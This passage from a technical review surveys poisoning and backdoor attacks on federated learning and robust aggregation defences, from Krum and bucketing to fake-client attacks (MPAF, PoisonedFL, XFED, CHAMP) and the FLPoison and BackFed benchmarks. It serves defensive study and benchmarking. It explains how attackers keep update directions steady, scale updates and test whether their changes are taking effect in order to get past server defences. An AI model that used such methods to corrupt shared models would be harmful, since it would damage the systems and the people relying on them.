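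The error of rules that choose a typical value therefore does not shrink as attackers become rarer. Allouah and colleagues prove this for Krum, the median and the geometric median using the same kind of example. This is why the earlier figure for Krum with one malicious client in 100 was 0.98, when the best possible ratio is about 0.01.

The attacker chooses its target by watching the honest updates for about one pass through the data and finding the direction in which they vary most. It then copies the client whose update lies furthest along that direction. This requires a lot of knowledge, because the attacker has to see the target's update in time to send the same one. Training on similar data would be a more realistic way to produce a close copy.

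Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them malicious. For the non-IID runs, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so most honest clients had images of only one or two digits. The last column adds bucketing, their proposed remedy, with buckets of two.

| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data | Non-IID data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
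| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The attack barely affected the plain average, which gives the five copies no more than their share of the weight. But the comparison has no attack-free runs on the same sorted data, so the varied data alone may explain part of the loss under Krum and the medians. In a separate test on unbalanced data with no attacker, these rules scored 9 to 18 points below the plain average.

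### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, and averages each group. It then applies a rule such as Krum or the median to the averages. If the ten clients above fall into the pairs (−1, +1), (−1, +1), (−1, −1), (+1, +1) and (+1, +1), the averages are 0, 0, −1, 1 and 1, and their median is 0.

Averaging updates in buckets of s clients reduces the expected squared distance between honest values by a factor of s, but one malicious client can corrupt a whole bucket. If five of 25 clients are malicious, buckets of two give 13 averages, up to five of which may be corrupted. Buckets of three would give nine averages, and the same five clients could corrupt a majority of them.

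Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing works only on average. If the shuffle had paired only equal values, the averages would have been −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, with a median of 1. The attacker has its best opportunities in rounds with such a shuffle.

Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. With ten clients, each +1 is averaged with the other five +1s and two −1s, which gives 0.5. Each −1 is averaged with the other three −1s and four +1s, which gives 0. The median is now 0.5 instead of 1. With 100 clients and two copies, the median falls from 1 to about 0.04, so the error shrinks when attackers are rare.

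The two-case argument still applies to mixing, though. Given 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, mixing keeps the 1s and changes the 6 to 2.25. That is the correct answer if the fifth client is honest, but the median of the mixed values is still 1.

Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has a worst-case ratio of κ (the measure used earlier to compare Krum and Multi-Krum), mixing brings it to at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

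This grows with f/n in the same way as the lower bound, which is why they call the method optimal, but the constants differ. For Krum with mixing and one malicious client in 100, their theorem for long training runs allows a final gradient of length up to 1.5G, about 30 times the unavoidable 0.05G. The formula also guarantees an improvement over the original rule only when fewer than one client in nine is malicious.

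The experiments nevertheless show a clear benefit outside that range. Allouah and colleagues trained 17 clients, four of them malicious, on MNIST with very uneven data. They ran five attacks, including the mimic attack and strengthened versions of both 2019 attacks on robust rules. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage; plain averaging reached 98.0% without an attack.

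| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst-case accuracy. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy was 92.0% without bucketing and 39.8% with it. Mixing gave every rule its best worst-case accuracy but still lost at least 19 points. These figures use the best accuracy reached at any point in training. Mixing also requires the server to compare every pair of updates, as Krum does, so it has the same problems with large rounds and secure aggregation.

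### Strong rules in high dimensions

The worst-case error of the coordinate-wise rules grows with √d, while strong robust rules have an error bound that does not depend on d.

As in DnC, the server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes or weakens the outliers along it. It repeats this until the remaining variance is no more than honest clients could plausibly produce. To pass this check, malicious clients must keep their combined shift small in every direction, so they can't add up a million small shifts into a large one.

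Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, found a weakness in how servers carry out this check. For a model with d parameters, the standard exact method for finding the direction of greatest variance takes on the order of d³ operations, or 10¹⁸ for a million parameters, and the server may have to repeat it many times in a round. Practical versions therefore split each update into short chunks and filter each chunk separately.

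This shortcut brings back the dependence on d. Suppose the server cuts a million parameters into 1,000 chunks of 1,000. The attacker can shift the result in each chunk by as much as the bound permits, say 0.1. The squared errors add up across the chunks, so the total error is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. Checking the whole update at once would limit the total error to about 0.1.

The HIDRA attack comes close to the largest possible error in every chunk. With 20% of the vectors corrupted, it lowered accuracy from over 80% to below 10% in several tests, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5%. The attacker knew the aggregation rule and the limit on the variance of honest vectors. The mathematical guarantee is still correct, but it applies to a calculation that these servers were not performing. HIDRA also shows that the guarantee can't be improved much in low dimensions.

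Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is fundamental, because for a certain class of inputs a fast strong rule would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance. The bottleneck may matter less when there are few clients. The researchers mention approximate methods that take about n²d operations for n clients and d parameters, which is only 2.5 billion for 50 clients and a million parameters. The attack is strong evidence against chunking, but weaker evidence that every strong rule fast enough to use must fail.

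### Matching crafted updates with poisoned data

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that, for one class of systems, clients that can send arbitrary vectors are no more powerful than clients that only poison their data. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* had conjectured that they are provably more powerful. The 2022 result makes these lower bounds more important, because in such systems they also apply to clients that only poison their data.

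"An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks" (2022) proves that an attacker can turn every gradient attack into a data-poisoning attack in any personalised federated learning system with a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee. In personalised federated learning, each client has its own model, and the system links these models so that clients learn from one another. The PAC guarantee means, roughly, that a client with enough honest data will very probably get a model close to the right one.

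The proof starts with the model the attacker wants, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains. The attacker generates random inputs and labels each one with that model's output. If the attacker wants the model y = 3x, for example, it can use the inputs 1, −2 and 0.5 with the labels 3, −6 and 1.5. Training on these examples as prescribed leads to y = 3x. The PAC guarantee that helps honest clients learn from their data also ensures that the system learns the attacker's model.

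Impossibility results for crafted gradients therefore also apply to data poisoning when clients' data differ greatly. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested a practical attack based on the proof on linear regression and classification, and report that it can be very effective. Data poisoning may still be harder in some settings. A PAC guarantee takes effect only once a client has enough data, so an attacker may need to invent many examples, and the theorem doesn't cover ordinary training of one shared neural network. It is therefore compatible with Fang and colleagues' poor results with data poisoning.

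### Certificates for individual predictions

Another kind of guarantee identifies which of a model's answers could change if an attack alters the model. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first general framework of this kind for backdoors in federated learning.

During training, the server clips the shared model's parameters and adds random noise to them. When the model is used, the server makes many noisy copies of it and takes a majority vote on each input. A slight change to the model is unlikely to overturn the vote if 900 of 1,000 copies read a digit as a 7, but it could easily do so if only 510 do.

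CRFL calculates a radius for each test input. The prediction for that input is certain to stay the same as long as the attacker's changes to the training data are smaller than the radius. The calculation accounts for the number of attackers, the share of their examples that they poisoned and the number of training rounds.

Suppose an image has a certified radius of 1. A trigger that brightens 25 pixels by 0.1 each has length 0.1 × √25 = 0.5, so the certificate covers it, counting only the change in the pixels. Brightening the same pixels by 1 each gives a length of 5, which is outside the radius, so the certificate guarantees nothing about it. Semantic backdoors use whole photographs with the wrong labels rather than slightly altered ones, so a small radius would probably not cover them.

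More noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested this trade-off with a backdoor attack called F3BA. CRFL stopped the attack once the noise was high enough for the radius to cover the whole trigger in every round, but the model then lost much of its accuracy.

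## Small attacker shares, fake clients and many-round attacks (2021–2026)

The lower bounds on undetected damage shrink as the share of malicious clients falls. The smallest guaranteed error is 0.29G when 20% of clients are malicious and, by the same formula, 0.005G when one in 10,000 is. Yet researchers had tested most of the untargeted attacks described so far with the attacker controlling 10% to 48% of clients.

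In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier attacks assumed control of an unrealistically large share of a system that trains on phones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had themselves designed min-max and other attacks that assumed 20% malicious clients. Their two co-authors worked at Google Research. The critique concerns only untargeted attacks.

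### The cost of controlling clients

Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. If the attacker bought phones for about $25 each and broke into their software, 20% of a billion phones would cost $5 billion, and 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. An attacker with a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, would not need to buy phones, but would have to escape anti-malware checks and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that such an attacker could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would then probably control the server too.

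They consider two kinds of attacker realistic for large deployments:

| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the device | Only to its training data | Full control of the training software |
| Sees the shared model | No | Whenever the server selects one of its devices |
| Realistic share of clients | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.01% |

Both attackers know the server's aggregation rule and the honest data on their own devices, but not other clients' data. The data poisoner can't use the app to study the model being trained, because the app runs a different model.

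The percentages are informed estimates from surveys and a discussion among specialists at a Google workshop, not counts of compromised devices in a real system.

### Accuracy at small shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues designed stronger data poisoning and model poisoning attacks to give the attacker a fair chance. Their data poisoner trains on large amounts of mislabelled data. Their model poisoner trains to increase the error on ordinary data, then scales the update to suit the server's aggregation rule.

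The server drew 25 or 50 clients a round for 500 or 1,000 rounds, and the data were non-IID. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records with 100 types of customer. Main-task accuracy under plain averaging was:

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
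| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures are from the paper's introduction. In its results section, the FEMNIST losses are about 5 points for data poisoning and only 2 for model poisoning. The shares are also hard to interpret in the smaller populations, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

The table only partly supports the conclusion of Shejwalkar and colleagues that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. They say a fall in accuracy from 85% to around 80% would matter to a commercial service, and model poisoning lowered the Purchase model's accuracy by 9 points.

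They attribute the robustness to client sampling. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 clients sampled per round, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious client, so the attacker takes part two or three times in 500 rounds. But under plain averaging, taking part once is enough to stop the model from learning. The experiments recorded the best accuracy from any round, which may largely reflect the rounds before the attacker first took part.

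Larger rounds also weaken this protection. If attackers controlled 0.01% of devices and each round used 6,500, as in the Japanese keyboard run, about 48% of rounds would include at least one malicious device.

The evidence for robustness is much stronger when the server uses a simple defence. Under norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at the realistic shares of malicious clients reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of the three datasets. Even with 1% of clients malicious, most reductions stayed below one point. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points under norm clipping.

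A short calculation shows how much a small share limits the attacker. Suppose a share p of clients is malicious and the server clips every update to length M. The malicious clients can then move the average by about p × M in a typical round, and over T rounds by at most about

p × T × M

Over 3,000 rounds, this is 0.3M with p = 0.01%, which is less than the length of one clipped update, and 600M with p = 20%. Honest training may also undo some of the movement.

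Norm clipping also takes about as much computation as plain averaging. With no attacker, a CIFAR-10 model reached 86.6% accuracy with either method, compared with 81.1% with Bulyan, 64.1% with CRFL and 46.9% with Krum. When attackers are very rare, a server that uses one of these last three rules may lose more accuracy to the defence than it would have lost to the attack.

Limiting the number of examples each client may use was a sufficient defense against data poisoning in most tests. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with up to 1% of clients malicious, the damage was negligible even when each malicious client held 1,000 times as much data as an average honest one. The app's training code could enforce such a limit, because a data poisoner by definition hasn't altered that code.

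This leaves the question open for backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had backdoored their word-prediction model under plain averaging with about 0.01% of Reddit users, the same share the critique allows a model poisoner.

### Small groups of organisations

In a consortium of 50 banks or hospitals, one malicious member is 2% of the group in every round, so a single attacker is not negligible.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider model poisoning impractical there, because members have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. An attacker would have to break into an organisation and stay undetected throughout training, or a member would have to risk breach of contract or criminal charges. They contrast this with ordinary data breaches, in which intruders copy information quickly and leave.

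They therefore tested only data poisoning by the organisations' own users, such as a bank's customers. In a group of 50 organisations, the attacks had a negligible effect under plain averaging. When the malicious users were spread evenly, honest users outnumbered them inside each organisation. When they were concentrated in a few organisations, honest organisations outnumbered the affected ones.

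The conclusion about model poisoning is based on incentives and security practice rather than experiments. If a member did turn malicious, the earlier results for groups of 10 to 50 clients would apply, and attacks on those groups often did serious damage.

### Fake clients

An attacker can control many clients much more cheaply by inventing them than by compromising real ones. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022), short for model poisoning attack based on fake clients, assumes that the attacker simulates phones in software and registers them as new participants. Fake clients have no honest data, so the attacker knows only the models the server sends out. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places MPAF at the end of a spectrum of attackers where both the cost and the required knowledge are lowest.

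The attacker picks a poor model w′, for instance one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

λ × (w′ − w)

where w is the current shared model and λ is a large number. If a parameter stands at 0.5 and its value in the poor model is −0.3, the fake clients send −0.8 times λ.

Cao and Gong compared MPAF with sending random noise and with reversing the shared model's last movement. They suspected that these other two attacks failed against robust rules because their effects pointed in different directions from round to round and cancelled out, whereas MPAF pushes the shared model toward the same target every round.

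The MPAF experiments used 1,000 genuine clients and counted fake clients as a percentage of these, so "10%" means 100 fake clients, or 9.1% of the total. With 1% fake clients, all three attacks reduced accuracy under plain averaging to the level of random guessing. Under the trimmed mean on Purchase, MPAF lowered accuracy by 32 points with 10% fake clients and by 49 points with 25%. The other two attacks lowered it by at most 4 points with 10%. Varying the share of clients selected each round from 1% to 100% made little difference, since fake clients made up about the same proportion of those selected.

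Adding norm clipping to the trimmed mean helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was at most 68% at any clipping bound, compared with 85% with neither clipping nor an attack. A tighter bound weakened the attack but also shortened honest updates so much that the model learned badly.

Cao and Gong also dispute the claim that plain averaging is robust against a few compromised phones. They argue that security concerns the worst case, and that a malicious client the server happens to select near the end of training can ruin the model before honest clients repair it. A server could recover from an obvious collapse by testing the final model and returning to an earlier one, but a loss of a few points of accuracy would be harder to notice.

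### Why small steps add up

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) took the point about cancellation further in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. In their attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker chooses a random update direction at the start of training and keeps it throughout.

Suppose that, after the server's defence has done its work, the malicious clients still move the model by a vector of length a in every round. If all the vectors point the same way, their sum after T rounds has length

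a × T

If the directions are random and independent, the squared length of the sum consists of T terms of a² plus products of vectors from different rounds. Those products are positive as often as negative and average zero. The squared length is therefore about a²T, and the length is about

a × √T

With a = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the steady attack moves the model by 100 and the random one by 1. A defence that shrinks every step to a tenth of its size would still let the steady attack move the model by 10.

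Xie and colleagues tested how steady existing attacks were by measuring the share of parameters in a malicious update that changed sign from one round to the next. They used MNIST and the trimmed mean. With MPAF, more than 35% of parameters changed sign every round, although the attack aims at a fixed model. This may be partly because a pull towards a fixed point reverses whenever a parameter passes that point.

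Fang and colleagues' attack changed only about 10% of signs for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the error rate was high. The share of signs that changed then rose above 40% for the last 1,500 rounds or so, and the model recovered. This change within a single run is good evidence that cancellation matters.

In PoisonedFL, the attacker randomly assigns each parameter a direction, +1 or −1, and every fake client pushes the parameter in that direction in every round. The attacker varies the sizes of the pushes to resemble honest updates, which it estimates from recent changes in the shared model.

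The attacker also checks whether its updates are affecting the shared model. If the server were rejecting them all, the model's movement would match the random signs for about half the parameters. For a million parameters, that is 500,000 matches with a standard deviation of 500, so even 502,000 would be strong evidence that the updates were having some effect. If the number of matches is consistent with chance, the attacker sends smaller updates.

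The main tests had 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients, and the server selected 10% of clients each round. A typical round therefore included about 24 fake clients, compared with one in every 200 rounds in the critique's FEMNIST test. The table gives error rates on MNIST:

| Defence | No attack | Min-max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
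| Norm clipping | 2.3% | 6.9% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 3.4% | 88.7% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 88.6% |

Guessing would give an error rate of about 90%. Min-max had access to every honest update in these tests, while the fake clients in the last two columns had access only to the shared model. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, PoisonedFL made the model perform at or near the level of guessing in 29 of 45 cases. It was least effective against FLAME on the Purchase dataset, where the error rate rose from 12% to 28%.

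An attack needs large enough steps as well as a steady direction. Özfatura and colleagues had found that shifts in the attack from *A Little Is Enough* point almost the same way in successive rounds, but that attack raised the trimmed mean's error rate here only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

PoisonedFL also does not overturn the critique at the attacker shares the critique considers realistic. The limit of p × T × M already assumes that every malicious step points the same way. Over 3,000 rounds, PoisonedFL's fake clients, a sixth of the total, could move a clipped average by up to 500 × M, while a share of 0.01% could move it by at most 0.3 × M. The smallest share Xie and colleagues tested was 1%.

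*Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, presented in 2026 by Zhao, Shi and colleagues, describes an attack that uses the same principle. The attacker keeps malicious updates inside the region that a defence accepts and chooses similar directions each round. The attacker's share can be anything below 50%.

### Attackers that do not communicate

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, agree that a botnet is hard to coordinate and doubt that fake clients would pass a server's identity checks. They propose compromised clients that never communicate with each other. Malware gives all of them the same instructions, and each one then works from its own data and the shared models it receives.

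Each malicious client computes an honest update and shifts it in a harmful direction. It uses the changes between successive shared models to estimate how large a shift would look normal. The attackers follow common instructions but still meet the definition of non-collusion, because they exchange nothing once they are in place.

Mouri and colleagues made 20% of clients malicious and mostly used IID data, on which clients working alone still produce similar updates. They also re-tested PoisonedFL. The next table shows how much accuracy fell on MNIST, in percentage points. For figures from the PoisonedFL paper, the drop is the error rate with the attack minus the error rate without it.

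| Defence | PoisonedFL in its own paper | PoisonedFL re-tested | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 81.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.2 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| FLTrust | 85.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FLAME | 85.7 | 3.6 | 79.2 |

XFED did severe damage under FLAME but modest damage under the older rules. Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage than XFED under the median and the trimmed mean. FLTrust kept XFED's damage below 9 points in every reported test, though Mouri and colleagues object that giving the server its own trusted data departs from the design of federated learning. The ranking was broadly similar in a test with 50,000 clients, in which the server selected 500 each round.

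The two sets of results for PoisonedFL differ widely. The original tests used non-IID data and ran for at least 2,500 rounds, whereas Mouri and colleagues ran about 250 rounds on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attack that depends on accumulation should have much less effect in a tenth of the rounds. The models and numbers of clients also differed, so neither paper shows how much each difference contributed.

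Removing communication between compromised devices makes an attack easier to run but doesn't reduce the number of devices it needs. Mouri and colleagues point out that 20% of a million clients is 200,000 devices, too many to coordinate reliably. Their own attack would still need 200,000 infected devices to match its experiments. They cite past malware that spread silently, which makes large infections conceivable but doesn't show that malware could reach a fifth of a particular app's users.

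### Attackers that watch the result

McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, use feedback in a backdoor attack called CHAMP. After each round, CHAMP tests the new shared model for signs that it has learned the backdoor. If it finds none, the server probably rejected or weakened the last malicious update, so the attacker makes the next one look more like an honest update. If it does find signs, the attacker puts more weight on the backdoor. CHAMP therefore adjusts the balance between attack and disguise during training, whereas constrain-and-scale fixes it with the number α.

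With CHAMP, the malicious clients may pool their data but cannot see the aggregation rule or the honest updates. McGaughey and colleagues report that CHAMP raised the attack success rate by 47.07% on average across nine robust aggregation rules and two datasets.

Feedback is useful only to an attacker who takes part often. If 50 clients are selected each round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of clients would see a new model about once in 200 rounds, and honest training might by then have erased any sign of the previous update. An attacker inside a group of hospitals would get feedback every round.

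The replies to the critique differ in the access they assume:

| Work | Malicious clients | Information beyond the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, model poisoning | Compromised devices that cooperate | Their own data and the aggregation rule |
| Cao and Gong | Fake | None |
| Xie and colleagues | Fake | None |
| Mouri and colleagues | Compromised devices that work alone | Each device's own data |
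| McGaughey and colleagues | Malicious clients that cooperate | Their pooled data |

All four replies assume a less knowledgeable attacker than the critique does, because none of their attackers needs to know the aggregation rule. However, the untargeted attacks assume that the attacker controls a far larger share of clients. Mouri and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, tested no share below 1%, which is 100 times what the critique allows a model poisoner. Only the fake-client proposal directly challenges the critique's estimate of cost, and that challenge holds only if the server lets fake clients register.

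### Checking a client's history

A server that stores each client's earlier updates could look for behaviour that honest training would not produce. Client momentum with centred clipping uses this history to expose small shifts that persist across rounds. FLDetector, one of the defences that Xie and colleagues tested, uses it to identify malicious clients. An honest client's updates should be consistent from round to round because they all come from the same data, but crafted updates may not be.

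On MNIST, FLDetector kept the error rate at its attack-free level of 4.7% under MPAF and the attack by Fang and colleagues, but the error rate reached 90% under PoisonedFL and 95% under min-max. Detection based on consistency is poorly suited to PoisonedFL because its fake clients are designed to be consistent.

A server could instead look for clients whose updates keep the same signs from round to round. Xie and colleagues tested this defence, then adapted the attack to flip a small random part of the fixed signs in each round, and report that this only slightly weakened it. If a tenth of the signs are flipped in each round, a parameter moves the intended way in nine rounds out of ten on average and back in the other, so its total movement is 80% of what it would be without the flips and still grows with T.

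*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers malicious clients that alternate between honest and malicious rounds to earn a good trust score. Even an imperfect history check may slow such clients down if it limits them to attacking in, for example, one round out of ten. But if many of them attack in the same round, the malicious share in that round can be much larger than expected.

Zhang and colleagues respond by judging each round separately. Their method requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. The server reduces all updates to the two directions in which they vary most, groups nearby ones, and uses the known clients to identify the honest group. A second step tries to recover honest clients that the grouping left out because their data is unusual. They report better results than earlier defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news-recommendation dataset,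 with both low and high shares of malicious clients. The known clients could be two hospitals that the rest of their group trusts, or a company's own devices, although those devices might not hold data like its customers'.

Like client momentum, these checks are of little use when phones take part only two or three times. The server also loses a rejected client's record if that client can register again under a new name.

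### Limiting fake registrations

Shejwalkar and colleagues had anticipated fake clients but excluded them by assumption. They argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should improve its security checks before it deploys federated learning. One such check is attestation, in which a device provides evidence that it is genuine and runs unmodified software. They mention Android's SafetyNet, which offers attestation. They also cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year.

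Neither they nor the researchers who proposed fake-client attacks measured how many fake clients a real system would admit. Cao and Gong argue that simulated phones are cheap to create. Mouri and colleagues reply that client verification may expose the fake clients. Both arguments are plausible, and the number admitted probably varies between services.

Registration checks can help even if some fake clients get through. If 100,000 fake clients joined a billion genuine ones, they would make up about 0.01% of the population, a share at which norm clipping was enough in the critique's tests. If they joined one million genuine clients, they would make up about 9%, close to the share at which MPAF cut the trimmed mean's accuracy by 32 points.

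## What attacks achieve when they are re-tested (2025–2026)

The people who design an attack usually choose the model, data, defences and number of malicious clients used to test it, and results can differ when others re-test it. PoisonedFL, for example, did about a tenth as much damage under median aggregation when another group re-tested it. Since 2025, several groups have run many published attacks and defences on common code, which makes it easier to separate an attack's effect from the effect of its original test conditions.

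FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is the broadest of these. It tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using IID and non-IID data and both FedSGD and FedAvg, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The benchmark calls the second scheme FedOpt, but it sets the server's learning rate to 1, which makes the scheme equivalent to FedAvg with equal weights. Every client takes part in every round, which could happen in a group of hospitals but would not in a population of phones.

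### Average damage

The next table gives main-task accuracy averaged over the defences. The first two columns are also averaged over both training schemes and both kinds of data.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | MNIST, FedSGD, IID | MNIST, FedSGD, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Random noise | 50.3% | 66.5% | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Sign flipping | 54.2% | 57.9% | 51.5% | 42.3% |
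| Fang and colleagues | 50.5% | 60.9% | 67.6% | 45.9% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 70.1% | 57.6% | 88.7% | 31.6% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 65.5% | 56.4% | 67.3% | 42.1% |
| Min-max | 65.7% | 60.3% | 87.2% | 27.6% |
| Mimic | 65.5% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 91.2% |

On CIFAR-10, random noise did as much damage as the optimised attack by Fang and colleagues, while the attack from *A Little Is Enough* lowered accuracy by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues blame the latter attack's formula, which produced shifts too small to matter, and say an attacker would have to tune the size of the shift by hand. *A Little Is Enough* had in effect done this in its own CIFAR-10 tests. The ranking was very different on MNIST, where random noise did less damage than any other attack except mimic.

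How the data were divided among clients could matter more than which attack was used. With FedSGD on MNIST, the min-max attack left accuracy at 87.2% when clients had IID data and 27.6% when they had non-IID data. Min-max has to keep its updates within a distance limit, and that limit is looser when clients' data vary more.

The training scheme also changed the results. Under FedSGD on CIFAR-10, min-max left 67.1% accuracy with IID data and 49.9% with non-IID data. Under FedAvg, it left 73.9% and 71.7%. The FedAvg results support the claim in *FedReview* that min-max is ineffective in practical federated training, but the claim does not hold generally, because min-max left only 35.2% accuracy on non-IID MNIST under FedAvg.

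### What the averages hide

Min-max lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 5.5 points across the 17 defences. The loss could be 5.5 points under each defence, or 47 points under two of them and none under the rest. The difference matters to a server's operator, who runs one defence and needs to know the worst that any attack can do to it. An attacker who learns which defence the server uses can choose an attack that suits it.

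Zhang and colleagues say that Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the geometric median are effective against random noise. The attack's high rank on CIFAR-10 therefore comes mostly from its results against other defences, and an operator who uses Krum would learn little from that rank.

The benchmark also reports averages for each defence, taken over the attacks. High accuracy and low attack success are good for the server.

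| Defence | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, MNIST | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
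| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |

FLTrust, helped by its trusted data, did best against untargeted attacks on both datasets, but backdoors still succeeded against it almost half the time on CIFAR-10. Krum and Multi-Krum were stronger against backdoors than against untargeted attacks. Norm clipping helped a lot against untargeted attacks but hardly at all against backdoors. FLAME had the most even results across the two types of attack.

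Bucketing had improved Krum in the original bucketing tests, but here it made Krum much worse, possibly because too many clients were malicious. With buckets of two, Krum's guarantee requires more than 4f + 4 clients, where f is the number of malicious clients, so a group of 20 with four malicious members already falls short.

In a separate MNIST test with 50 clients, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48%. Accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Even the 10% share is far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones.

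Khan and colleagues (2025) identified six recurring flaws in papers that propose defences, and found that about 30% of the papers test only on MNIST and 40% use simple attacks. Testing on MNIST alone can mislead. In the table, Krum did worse than a plain average against untargeted attacks on MNIST, but better on CIFAR-10.

### Backdoors and the timing of the attack

The most successful backdoor attack in FLPoison was also one of the simplest. In BadNets, a malicious client pastes a fixed pattern onto some of its training images, gives them the attacker's label and then trains as prescribed. In these tests it did this to 20 images in every batch of 64. The averages over all defences, schemes and kinds of data were:

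| Attack | Success, MNIST | Success, CIFAR-10 | Main-task accuracy, MNIST | Main-task accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 73.3% | 74.2% | 94.2% | 69.7% |
| Model replacement | 58.4% | 57.3% | 69.9% | 63.4% |
| Edge-case backdoor | 59.7% | 40.5% | 84.5% | 66.2% |
| Neurotoxin | 52.2% | 25.5% | 82.9% | 69.0% |
| Alternating minimisation | 43.0% | 5.1% | 88.6% | 58.2% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the more elaborate attacks require an attacker to adjust several settings for each dataset. The test conditions probably matter as well. FLPoison's malicious clients never leave, so these averages don't measure how long a backdoor lasts after the attackers leave, which is what Neurotoxin is designed to improve. Model replacement was meant for a single round near convergence.

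In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors under conditions closer to training on phones. 10% of all clients were malicious, and the server drew some of the clients at random each round (ten of 100 on CIFAR-10). The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. The table compares the success rates of this repeated attack with those of an attack in which the malicious clients all act in a single round and boost their updates. Both attacks use a fixed pattern.

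| Aggregation rule | Repeated attack, no boosting | One round, boosted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |

With a plain average, the boosted attack was much more effective than ordinary trigger poisoning, the reverse of FLPoison's ranking. The ranking of the defences also changed. Krum largely stopped the repeated attack but not the boosted one, because the boosted updates were close together. The trimmed mean and norm clipping removed the boosted updates but did little against small updates. An operator who tested only one kind of attack could easily choose the wrong defence.

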